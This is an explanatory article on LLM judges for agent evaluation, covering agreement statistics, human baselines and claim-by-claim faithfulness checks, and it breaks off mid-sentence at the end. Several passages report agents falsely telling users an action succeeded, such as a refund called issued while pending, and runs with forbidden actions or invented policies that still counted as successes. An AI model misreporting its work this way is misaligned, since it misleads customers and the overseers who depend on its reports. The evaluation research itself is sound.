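# Model-based graders in agent evaluation: calibration against human labels and the use of disagreement

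## How a language model grades an agent's work

A model grader, also called an "LLM judge" or "autograder", is a language model that scores the work of another AI system. That system is often an agent, which is a language model that works through a task over many steps, calling software tools (such as a database query, a payment function or a web browser) and changing its environment. Ordinary code can check some of this work, such as whether a booking exists. It can't look up whether the agent explained a decision correctly or asked a sensible question, so evaluators have a person or, more cheaply, a model grader judge these. Model graders also make mistakes, so users need to estimate their errors.

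Most of the vocabulary follows Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide published in January 2026. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A run (Anthropic's word is "trial") is one attempt at a task, together with the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results. An agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so evaluators usually run each task several times. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends, which can differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader is any procedure that scores some aspect of a run, and one task may have several graders.

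In a hypothetical run, a customer with two open orders at an online shop writes "cancel my order". The agent picks one of the orders without asking, calls a refund tool, and gets back the status "pending". It then tells the customer that the refund has been issued. The shop's rubric, a written list of criteria for such conversations, requires an identity check first. A grader can assess this run for faithfulness (whether the tool results support what the agent told the customer), clarification quality (whether the agent should have asked which order the customer meant), and rubric conformance (whether the run met the shop's written criteria).

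### Code, models and people as graders

| Grader | What it can check in the refund case | What it cannot check, or checks badly |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether a refund record exists and with what status; whether the identity tool ran before the refund tool | Whether the reply gives the customer a fair account; whether "my order" needed a question |
| Language model | Whether the reply fits the tool results; whether a question was in order | The state of the database, unless the evaluator supplies it; fine points that a vague criterion leaves open |
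| Human rater | All of these, and whether the criteria themselves make sense | Thousands of runs at a bearable price; cases on which informed people differ |

Evaluators usually combine code checks with model graders. In a support task that Anthropic sketches, similar to the one above, code verifies that the refund has the status "processed", that the agent called the identity tool, that the amount did not exceed 100 and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A model grader judges three written assertions, including that the agent showed empathy and that it based its response on the policy it had looked up. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of customer-service agents, offers a similar mixture. Task designers can choose among a comparison of databases, assertions about the final state, a search for required tool calls, a check that the agent passed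 on certain information, and plain-language statements about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue".

Grading by code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can be badly wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and outscored an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks involve requests that the airline's rules forbid, and doing nothing counted as success. Code can also reject correct answers. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs to the grading and the tasks and a switch to a less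 restrictive agent set-up, but Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed.

A check of the outcome can also be correct but miss violations along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 to rescore the τ-bench runs of three agents. GPT-5 found at least one violation, such as a forbidden action or an invented policy, in between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. These figures include the grader's own errors. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, which suggests that false alarms were rare in those tasks but cannot reveal violations that the grader missed.

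Model graders are often poor at detecting when an agent falsely claims to have completed an action. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that runs with such claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks of τ²-Bench and 48% in the retail tasks. Advani then tested how well five judge models, under five prompts, could tell these runs from real successes. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one (0.5 is chance). No combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges gave credit for confident closing language. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but querying the database would settle most such cases without a judge.

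Human raters supply the standard for checking code and model graders, but they are expensive and don't always agree. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through hundreds of steps, cites the high cost of human review as the reason for using model judges. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs as success or failure, with two to four students on each run. Pairs of students gave the same label 88.4% of the time, and they resolved disagreements by discussion. Anthropic advises using code graders where possible, model graders where necessary or where flexibility helps, and human graders sparingly, to validate the others.

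### One check, from prompt to score

To have a model grade the refund conversation, an evaluator first assembles a prompt. A typical one, from *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for model graders, contains the agent's instruction, the record of the run, and a few guidelines telling the grader to be neutral, look for errors, and explain its reasoning. The grader writes its analysis and ends with TRUE or FALSE in a fixed format, so that a program can extract the verdict.

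The contents of that prompt can matter more than the choice of model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold on a public collection of claims with known labels. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Without the source document, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795, so even the worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it. However, Kumar and colleagues work for a vendor, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they fixed in advance and tested met the bar they had set.

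The material a grader lacks when it judges an agent is often the middle of the run. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk, generated runs that were correct by construction, and planted a single fault in copies of them, for instance a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six fault types did not change a word of the agent's final reply. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs equally often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. It remained poor at checking the reply itself. Of four invented promises that Mohammadi added to replies, it caught one every time and the other three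 once in 42 attempts.

In the shop's case, a grader given only the request and the reply has no access to the word "pending". However, graders should not always be given everything. The judges in *Counsel* (2026) score single steps and receive only what the agent had at that step, because a judge meant to criticise an agent while it works cannot know what happens later. Graders can also gather evidence themselves. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes graders that can use tools to fetch missing facts before they reach a verdict.

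The criterion comes next, and its wording matters a good deal. The customer-service criteria in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) list what to flag and what not to flag. Opening an account based on a name alone is a violation, as is cancelling something the customer did not request or confirm. Refusing a cancellation that policy forbids is correct. Even these careful criteria don't settle the two-order case, since the customer did request a cancellation, though perhaps of the other order. Anthropic recommends a separate grader for each quality rather than one for all of them. A small comparison in *ParaAgent* (2026) gives some support to separating the qualities. On 100 runs, the same judge matched human labels on 89% of its verdicts about general quality, but on 83% for faithfulness and 81% for usefulness.

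The evaluator must also choose the form of the grader's answer. The simplest is pass or fail. A scale records degrees, but graders need a shared idea of what separates a 3 from a 4. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), for example, a judge and three human annotators scored travel-planning runs from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. In a pairwise choice, the grader picks the better of two responses. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this format as the most common. A pairwise choice can rank one agent above another even when both handle refunds unacceptably. Anthropic also advises letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it does not invent a reason for a verdict.

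When a grader can give a third answer besides pass and fail, the evaluator must decide how to count it. Suppose a grader passes 70 runs, fails 20 and returns "Unknown" on 10. The pass rate is 70% if unknowns count as failures and 78% if the evaluator drops them. *ParaAgent* uses the answers YES, PARTIAL and NO, and counts PARTIAL as NO. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) lets human raters mark an item "ambiguous" and counts every such mark as agreement with the judge, which can only raise the reported agreement.

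Finally, a program combines the verdicts. Under binary scoring, a run passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. Under weighted scoring, each criterion has a weight reflecting its importance, and a run passes if the total weight of the criteria it meets reaches a threshold. A hybrid might make the identity check compulsory and weight everything else. The agent's reported score is usually the share of its runs that pass. The choice of scoring rule can change how agents rank. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%. When Cao and colleagues counted only the successful runs that also passed six further checks, Mistral fell to 16% and Kimi to 27%. Where customers need the same service every time, evaluators may instead report pass^k, the probability that all of k runs succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of independent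 runs has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%.

### The grader's verdicts beside human labels

To check how far a language model judge's scores can be trusted, evaluators have people label some of the same runs. The comparison is fair only if the people and the judge work from the same material. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each expert received exactly what the judge had: its instructions, the completion criteria and the list of database changes.

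Here is an invented example, with 100 support runs and a single criterion:

| | Grader: pass | Grader: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: pass | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Human label: fail | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of runs on which the grader and the human agree, here (76 + 12) / 100, or 88%. If we treat the human label as correct for now, sensitivity is the share of passing runs that the grader passes (76 / 80, or 95%), and specificity is the share of failing runs that it fails (12 / 20, or 60%). Despite 88% agreement, the grader passes eight of the twenty failing runs. A grader that passed everything would reach 80% agreement on this set with a specificity of zero, which is why researchers also use statistics that subtract the agreement expected by chance. The grader passes 84% of runs and the human passes 80%, a gap that a correction based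 on the grader's two error rates can address.

Percent agreement also depends on the mix of good and bad runs. If half of the 100 runs were bad and the grader kept the same sensitivity and specificity, agreement would drop from 88% to 77.5%. Mohammadi's experiment contains an extreme case, in which a smaller judge flagged 297 of the 300 faulty runs and all 100 clean ones. The experiment counts a faulty run as the positive, so its "sensitivity" is the share of faults caught. With a pass as the positive, the smaller judge's sensitivity is zero and its specificity is 99%. Its percent agreement is 74%, higher than the 63% of the judge that saw only the request and the reply, because three quarters of the runs were faulty.

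## Measuring agreement between a grader and human raters

Percent agreement is easy to misread because two raters can often agree by chance. Suppose a person and a grader each pass 90% of runs at random. They both pass about 81% of the runs (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail about 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on about 82%. For raters with these pass rates, 90% agreement is only about 8 percentage points better than chance.

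### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic for two raters that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is the two raters' observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is the product of the raters' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than chance predicts.

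Here are two invented sets of 100 runs, both with 90% agreement:

| | Both pass | Only the human passes | Only the grader passes | Both fail | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the runs fail | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |
| One run in ten fails | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 82% | 0.44 |

When half the runs fail, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. When one run in ten fails, it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The drop reflects a real weakness, because the grader catches only 5 of 10 failures in the second set, compared with 45 of 50 in the first. Criteria that agents rarely violate, such as an identity check before a refund, produce sets like the second, and the evaluator wants to find those rare violations.

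Kappa also reveals graders that give every run the same verdict. A grader that passes every run has a kappa of exactly 0, whatever its percent agreement. Mohammadi's smaller judge, which flagged almost every run, has a kappa of about −0.01 despite 74% agreement.

However, kappa doesn't show which way a grader errs. Suppose a person passes 50 of 100 runs, and the grader passes the same 50 plus 10 more. Agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.80, as in the balanced set above, where the errors cancelled out. But this grader's pass rate is 60%, compared with the human rate of 50%.

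Like percent agreement, kappa depends on the mix of passing and failing runs. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 if half the runs fail, but 0.59 if one in ten does. A kappa from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to another, and so is any fixed rule about what counts as a good kappa. Publishing all four counts is better, since readers can compute every other statistic from them.

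### Ordered scales and several raters

On a scale from 1 to 5, a grader that gives a 4 where a person gives a 5 has made a smaller mistake than one that gives a 1. Plain kappa counts both disagreements equally. Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by its size, often using the square of the distance between the two scores, so that a gap of four points gets sixteen times the penalty of a gap of one. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

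Suppose a person scores 100 runs as 0 (fail), 1 (partial) or 2 (pass), using the three scores 30, 40 and 30 times. Two graders use the scores in the same proportions, and each matches the person on 80 runs. On the other 20, the first grader is always off by one point, while the second always scores a pass as a fail or a fail as a pass. Both have an unweighted kappa of 0.70. Weighting disagreements by squared distance gives a kappa of 0.83 for the first grader and 0.33 for the second.

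Kappa compares two raters who have scored the same items. Human-labelled sets often have more raters than that, with gaps where someone skipped an item. Krippendorff's alpha handles these cases, which is why Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, a study of when models can replace human annotators, chose it as their measure. Its formula is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

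The observed disagreement is the average disagreement between pairs of ratings given to the same item. The expected disagreement is the average between pairs drawn from all the ratings pooled together, regardless of item. Disagreement between two ratings can be measured as a yes or no, or as a distance on a scale. An item with only one rating has no pairs, so it is excluded.

With two raters and complete data, alpha is usually close to kappa. For the set in which one run in ten fails, alpha is 0.45. They differ more when one rater is much more lenient, because kappa uses each rater's own pass rate to estimate chance agreement, while alpha uses the pooled pass rate. If a person passes 50 of 100 runs and a grader passes those 50 and 30 others, kappa is 0.40 and alpha is 0.34.

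Many studies of graders report a correlation instead. Pearson's correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line, so adding a constant to one of them does not change it. If a person scores four runs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the grader scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1.0, even though the two never give the same score. Weighted kappa with squared distances is 0.71 for the same scores. If a run needs a 4 to pass, the person passes one run and the grader passes two. A grader that is equally lenient with all agents can still rank them correctly, but its pass rates are too high.

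Agreement can also be high when correlation is uninformative. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a set of news summaries that experts scored from 1 to 5. On factual consistency with the article, the experts' majority score was 5 for 89% of the summaries. A grader that always answers 5 would match the experts' majority score 89% of the time, but its correlation with the experts would be undefined because its scores never vary.

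### People as the baseline

Whether a kappa of 0.44 between a grader and a human rater is poor depends on how well human raters agree with each other. If two trained people labelling the same runs reach only 0.45, the grader agrees with a person about as well as another person would, and the criterion probably needs work. If they reach 0.90, the grader is performing poorly. Omar and colleagues collected 20 datasets of human labels, in which alpha among raters ranged from 0.01, for preferences between synthetic voices, to 0.90. Human agreement has to be measured on the same items the grader rated, because some items are harder to agree on than others, and some have more than one reasonable rating.

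The grader and the human raters must also be measured against the same kind of label. Researchers often compare a grader with the average or majority label of several people, but compare the people with each other one at a time. This favours the grader, because combining labels cancels some of the noise in each person's scores and gives the grader a steadier target than the people had.

The size of this advantage is easy to calculate. Suppose that raters' scores have similar spreads, that any two raters correlate at r, and that the grader correlates at g with a single rater. Its correlation with the average of k raters is then

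g × √( k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) )

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) gives a case in which averaging the human ratings reverses the conclusion. On one rubric, model judges correlated at 0.418 with a single human rater, while the raters correlated at 0.474 with each other. Against the average of three raters, the judges' correlation rose to 0.519, as the formula predicts. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 makes the judges seem better than the human raters, although a judge agrees with a single rater less well than another rater does.

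Their remedy is to hold one rater out. They average the other two raters, compare both the held-out rater and each judge with that average, and repeat this for every rater. On the same rubric, the judges then reach a correlation of about 0.49 and the held-out person about 0.55. (Mukherjee and colleagues report these as angles of 60.7° and 56.4°. The cosine of the angle is the correlation, so a smaller angle means closer agreement.)

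Some studies still measure judges and human raters against different targets. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) validated three uses of model judges against five domain experts, with 135 items for each use. Kappa between the judge and the experts' majority label was 0.82 for scientific validity, 0.84 (weighted) for whether an equation had the right structure, and 0.77 for whether a model had recalled a known formula. Each value fell within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. This agreement is high, and reporting the human range is useful. But a majority label from five experts is a more stable target than one expert's label, so falling within that range doesn't show that the judge is as good as an expert.

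### Agreement among model graders

Human labels are expensive, but agreement among several model graders is a weak substitute unless their errors are independent. Suppose three graders are each right on 80% of runs. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right 98% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it is right only 80% of the time, no more often than a single grader's verdict. Agreement among the graders cannot establish that their errors are independent, because shared errors also produce agreement.

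Mukherjee and colleagues set out to test this with 42 judges, counting fine-tuned versions, on two benchmarks in Indian languages. The more informative benchmark has 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. Three people rated every answer independently, and so did five models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B). One rubric, task quality, concerned constraints that a rater can verify. Mukherjee and colleagues class the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, as subjective. The average correlations between pairs were:

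| Rubric | Judge with judge | Judge with person | Person with person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

On the two subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with each other about as well as the human raters did, but they agreed with the human raters much less. Someone who saw only the judges' scores could not have detected this gap. The hallucination rubric is one of the two, although it asks whether an answer contains unsupported content, which sounds like a factual matter. The human raters agreed with each other only weakly on this rubric.

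The table also allows a rough test of independence. If the judges had in common only the quality that the people were responding to, two judges should correlate at about the square of the judge–person correlation divided by the person–person correlation. This predicts 0.12 for linguistic acceptability, 0.16 for hallucinations and 0.37 for task quality, but the observed correlations are 0.36, 0.35 and 0.53. The judges therefore share something that the people do not, even on the verifiable rubric. It could be a common bias or a real quality that the raters overlooked, and these correlations are not enough to tell which.

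Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. On the other benchmark, which covers health advice, the two judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different vendors, and the closest pair was a version of Qwen3 and GPT-4o. When choosing the better of two answers, the judges had a kappa of 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. In examples Mukherjee and colleagues examined, the judges rewarded medical completeness, while people gave weight to affordability and reassurance. However, the benchmark merges the labels of 15 annotators without recording who gave which, so nobody can measure how well the annotators agreed with each other. Some of the gap between the two kappas may come from noise in the labels.

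Averaging more judges helps up to a point. On task quality, two judges together were closer to the other two raters than a held-out person was. On the subjective rubrics, even the average of all five judges fell short of a person, with a correlation of about 0.38 against 0.43 on linguistic acceptability and about 0.41 against 0.44 on hallucinations. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude by extrapolation that no number of such judges would close the gap. But the gap on hallucinations is small, and a panel that does nearly as well as one extra person could be worth having. An evaluator can find out whether a panel does that well only by collecting human labels. Fine-tuning judges on human labels for the health benchmark widened the spread of their scores to match the human spread, but raised their correlation with people only from 0.08 to 0.13.

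These results come from a single verifiable rubric, Indian-language material and models that newer ones have surpassed. The effect also varied greatly between languages, from a gap between judge–judge and judge–person correlation of 0.227 in Bengali to one of 0.005 in Telugu. Other judges may well do better on other tasks. But consensus can replace human labels in general only if the judges are independent, and here independence failed on every rubric. Disagreement between graders is more useful than agreement. If two graders disagree on a pass or fail, at least one is wrong or the item is ambiguous, so it makes sense to send that run to a person.

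### The alternative annotator test

Even a well-matched comparison leaves the evaluator to decide whether the grader is good enough. Calderon and colleagues turn this into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. Their "alternative annotator test" asks whether the model is at least as good a choice as recruiting another human annotator. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label a random sample of items, and the model labels the same items.
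2. The evaluator sets one person aside, say Ana. On each item, the evaluator works out what share of the remaining people gave the model's label, and what share gave Ana's. For numerical scores, the evaluator measures distance from the others' scores instead.
3. The evaluator finds the proportion of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as Ana does, and the proportion on which Ana matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
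4. A paired t-test checks whether the model's proportion is significantly greater than Ana's proportion minus a margin, ε (epsilon). This margin is a handicap in the model's favour, because its labels are cheaper.
5. The evaluator repeats the comparison for each person, with a correction for running several tests (the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure).
6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

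Suppose the model and Ana tie on 88 of 100 runs, the model does better on 5, and Ana does better on 7. The model's proportion is 0.93 and Ana's is 0.95, a difference of 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.035. The model beats Ana comfortably with ε at 0.15, where the t-statistic is (0.02 − 0.15) / 0.035, or about −3.7, but doesn't beat her with ε at 0.05, where it is about −0.9.

The choice of ε can decide the outcome. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. When they varied ε for four models across their ten datasets, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with ε below 0.05. They set ε higher for experts because experts cost more and are more reliable. But this makes the test most lenient where human labels are most trustworthy, which is hard to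 defend when a wrong verdict has serious consequences. An evaluator should at least fix ε before seeing the results.

The test also assumes that the group's labels are close to the truth. If all the annotators miss the same kind of error and the model misses it too, the model still scores well. A model can also outperform careless annotators more easily, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report agreement among the annotators alongside the result. The t-test needs at least 30 items per annotator, and the same annotators must label all or most of the items.

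Skewed labels cause a more practical problem. On the summaries where 89% of majority scores are 5, a grader that always answers 5 passes the test because it ties with each person on most items. Mistral-7B, the weakest model on most of the other datasets, was the only one to pass on factual consistency without examples in its prompt, because it too gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each item by the rarity of its majority label, so that a few failures count as much as many passes. Agent evaluations should use this correction for criteria that agents rarely violate.

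With these reservations, the results are mixed. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed under some form of prompting. None passed on the tenth, a set of expert comparisons between chatbot answers, which is the dataset most like the grading of an assistant. The six models were of the GPT-4o generation, and Omar and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original test, have since tested newer models with a different procedure. They draw three human labels per item, replace one at random with the model's, and check whether alpha falls by more than a small margin. Unlike the original test, this procedure doesn't require the same people to label every item.

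Omar and colleagues found that models passed the test in 71 of 201 (35%) combinations of model and dataset, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. The task mattered more than the model. Every text model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on judging persuasiveness or on a dataset about loneliness. On the loneliness dataset, people had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one person with the best model lowered it to 0.61. On an image dataset with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test separates better annotators from worse ones, at least on an objective task. A pass means little when people barely agree. In simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against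 using the test where alpha is under 0.2.

Passing either test gives little information about a grader's pass rate. In the example with Ana, all 12 runs on which she and the model did not tie could be ones that the model passed and she failed. The model would still pass the test, but those runs alone would make its pass rate 12 points higher than hers.

### What 50 or 100 labelled runs establish

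Both tests need only modest samples. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items, and Omar and colleagues find that about 100 often suffice. This may suggest that 100 labels are enough to know a grader's error rates, but they are not. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true values that a sample leaves plausible. The following intervals apply to the two invented sets above, with the same proportions at each sample size:

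| Measured value | 50 runs | 100 runs | 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% agreement | 79–96% | 83–94% | 87–93% |
| Kappa 0.80, half the runs fail | 0.63–0.97 | 0.68–0.92 | 0.74–0.86 |
| Kappa 0.44, one run in ten fails | 0.04–0.85 | 0.16–0.73 | 0.30–0.59 |
| Specificity 50%, one run in ten fails | 17–83% | 24–76% | 35–65% |

With 100 labelled runs, 10 of them failures, the share of all failures the grader catches could be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. With 50 runs, kappa could fall almost anywhere between chance-level and excellent agreement. Percent agreement has the narrowest intervals of the four measures but is the least informative here. How well specificity can be estimated depends on the number of failing runs, so an evaluator who wants to know how many failures a grader catches should label more failing runs in particular.

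These intervals also assume that the runs are independent. If the 100 runs are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, the same grader error may affect all ten attempts at a task, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate.

The replacement tests can work with fewer labels because they only check whether the model is worse than a person by more than a chosen margin, which is easy to rule out when the margin is wide. At this sample size, they can still reject a good model. In simulations by Omar and colleagues with four possible labels, their test accepted 88% of models that were truly better than the human annotators when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. They also found that tasks with only two labels, of which pass or fail is the most common, need more items.

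## Faithfulness: whether the agent's statements match its evidence

An agent's statement is faithful if the documents and tool results the agent had at the time support it. Agreement between graders and human raters varies widely across studies, even though both can check statements against the same written evidence. Some studies report kappas above 0.8, while in others graders and raters give the same label to little more than half of the items. This is partly because some people interpret "support" more strictly than others, and partly because evidence is easy to miss.

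### Faithful, true and complete

A statement is faithful if it matches the agent's evidence, even if the statement is false. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of summaries written by language models, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that repeats this claim is faithful, and one that corrects it by calling water odorless is unfaithful.

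In the refund case, the tool's reply and the shop's database can also differ:

| Tool result the agent received | Refund in the database when the agent replied | The reply "the refund has been issued" |
|---|---|---|
| "pending" | Still pending | Unfaithful and false |
| "pending" | Completed, but the agent never checked again | Unfaithful but true |
| "processed" | Missing, because the tool was faulty | Faithful but false |
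| "processed" | Completed | Faithful and true |

A faithfulness grader should fail both replies that followed "pending". A database query would pass the agent's lucky guess and fail the reply that relied on a faulty tool. An evaluator usually wants both checks, because the grader tests whether a reply matches the agent's evidence and the query tests whether it is correct.

A faithful answer can also leave out nearly everything the user wanted. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced Google's test of whether long answers stick to a supplied document, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) updated it. The later paper gives the example of a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and is told that it is good because it is renewable and clean, but has some challenges too. The document supports this answer, but the answer is useless to the user. FACTS therefore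 checks separately whether an answer addresses the request, and disqualifies it if it doesn't. For research agents, Anthropic suggests separate checks of whether the retrieved sources support the claims, whether the answer covers the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative.

Researchers also use "faithful" in a different sense, to describe stated reasoning that reflects the computation behind a model's answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues note in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) that the explanation a user reads may not reflect that computation. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) separates this problem from false claims about actions, which an evaluator can check against the agent's tool records. A grader with the full record can see whether the agent ran the identity check, but cannot tell from it whether the result was the agent's reason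 for approving the refund.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose the agent tells the customer: "I've cancelled order 1182. Your refund of $40 has been issued and should reach you within five days." A grader usually checks such a reply in four steps:

1. It splits the reply into claims: the agent cancelled order 1182, the refund is $40, the shop has issued it, and it should arrive within five days.
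2. It looks for the evidence on each claim, here in the results of the cancellation and refund tools and in the shop's policy.
3. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered.
4. It combines the labels. Under the strict rule, a single claim without support fails the whole reply.

The label for the claim that the refund was "issued" depends on what "pending" means in the tool's output. If the shop hasn't sent the money, the tool result contradicts the claim. If the shop has sent it but the customer's bank hasn't credited it yet, the claim is correct. Graders and human raters therefore need the tool's documentation. Without it, "not covered" is a defensible label, and the reply still fails under the strict rule.

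Errors can enter at each step. Splitting can remove the context needed to understand a claim. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, an audit of datasets for checking claims against documents, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had a model read each statement without its document. They discarded about 42% of their examples because the statement was ambiguous or impossible to verify on its own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." If claims are too large, a grader can miss one unsupported detail in an otherwise accurate sentence.

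A grader can also miss the evidence for a claim, so that a supported claim looks made up. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, guard against the opposite error, in which the grader makes up evidence. Their grader copies every passage relevant to a sentence, and each passage must appear word for word in the agent's input. A further check then determines whether the passages together support the sentence. For 75% of the relevant sentences, the passages the grader found agreed with those of human annotators.

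*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison with human raters for the labelling step. TREC is a long-running series of text-retrieval competitions, and this one tested systems that write answers with citations. Human raters and GPT-4o each judged whether a cited passage gave an answer sentence full, partial or no support. On the 6,742 sentence-passage pairs that raters labelled without seeing GPT-4o's label, the two agreed 56% of the time, a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o gave the more generous label on about 31% of these pairs and the stricter one on about 13%. The most common disagreement was over passages that GPT-4o labelled partial support and the rater labelled no support.

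This leniency affects scores more than rankings. With full support counted as 1 and partial support as 0.5, GPT-4o's labels averaged 0.64 and the raters' averaged 0.53. GPT-4o and the raters ranked the competing systems similarly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.79.

On another 4,165 pairs, the raters saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and the match rate rose to 72%. The different topics of these pairs may have contributed to the rise, but seeing a label probably pulls raters towards it. Labels collected this way are not an independent check on the grader.

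The raters also made mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the rater disagreed. For pairs from the condition without visible labels, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51%, with the original rater on 31%, and with neither on 18%. This is one person's judgment, but it suggests that many apparent grader errors were rater errors. Some raters overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others marked full support where the passage contained none, and Thakur and colleagues suspect they relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or treated a passage on a similar theme as partial support.

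### The strict rule and the labels people give

Under the strict rule, which fails an answer if any claim is flagged, the chance of wrongly failing a faithful answer grows with the number of claims. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, and these errors are independent, it will fail 18% of fully faithful answers with 10 claims and 64% of those with 50.

People asked for one label on a whole text often don't seem to fail it for a single unsupported sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open models judge every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. They combined each summary's verdicts in two ways: the minimum, which fails a summary if any sentence fails, and the mean, which gives partial credit. They then compared both scores with the human label for the whole summary. On two benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the mean for all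 five models. On the other two, they did so for three of the five.

Model errors alone could produce this pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum completely but the mean only slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore had 492 sentences labelled by hand, and found that each model's error rate was below the level at which their test would give misleading results. They also examined summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. A reviewer confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. Such summaries made up 2% to 40% of those that people had passed, depending on the benchmark.

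Raters may have forgiven these errors or missed them, and the data don't show which. Either way, a grader that catches every unsupported sentence will disagree with their labels and look worse than a lenient grader. Evaluators who want to apply the strict rule should have people label each claim, then combine those labels the same way the grader does.

FACTS uses the strict rule and asks its judges for one verdict on the whole response. Its developers compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall they published imply these counts:

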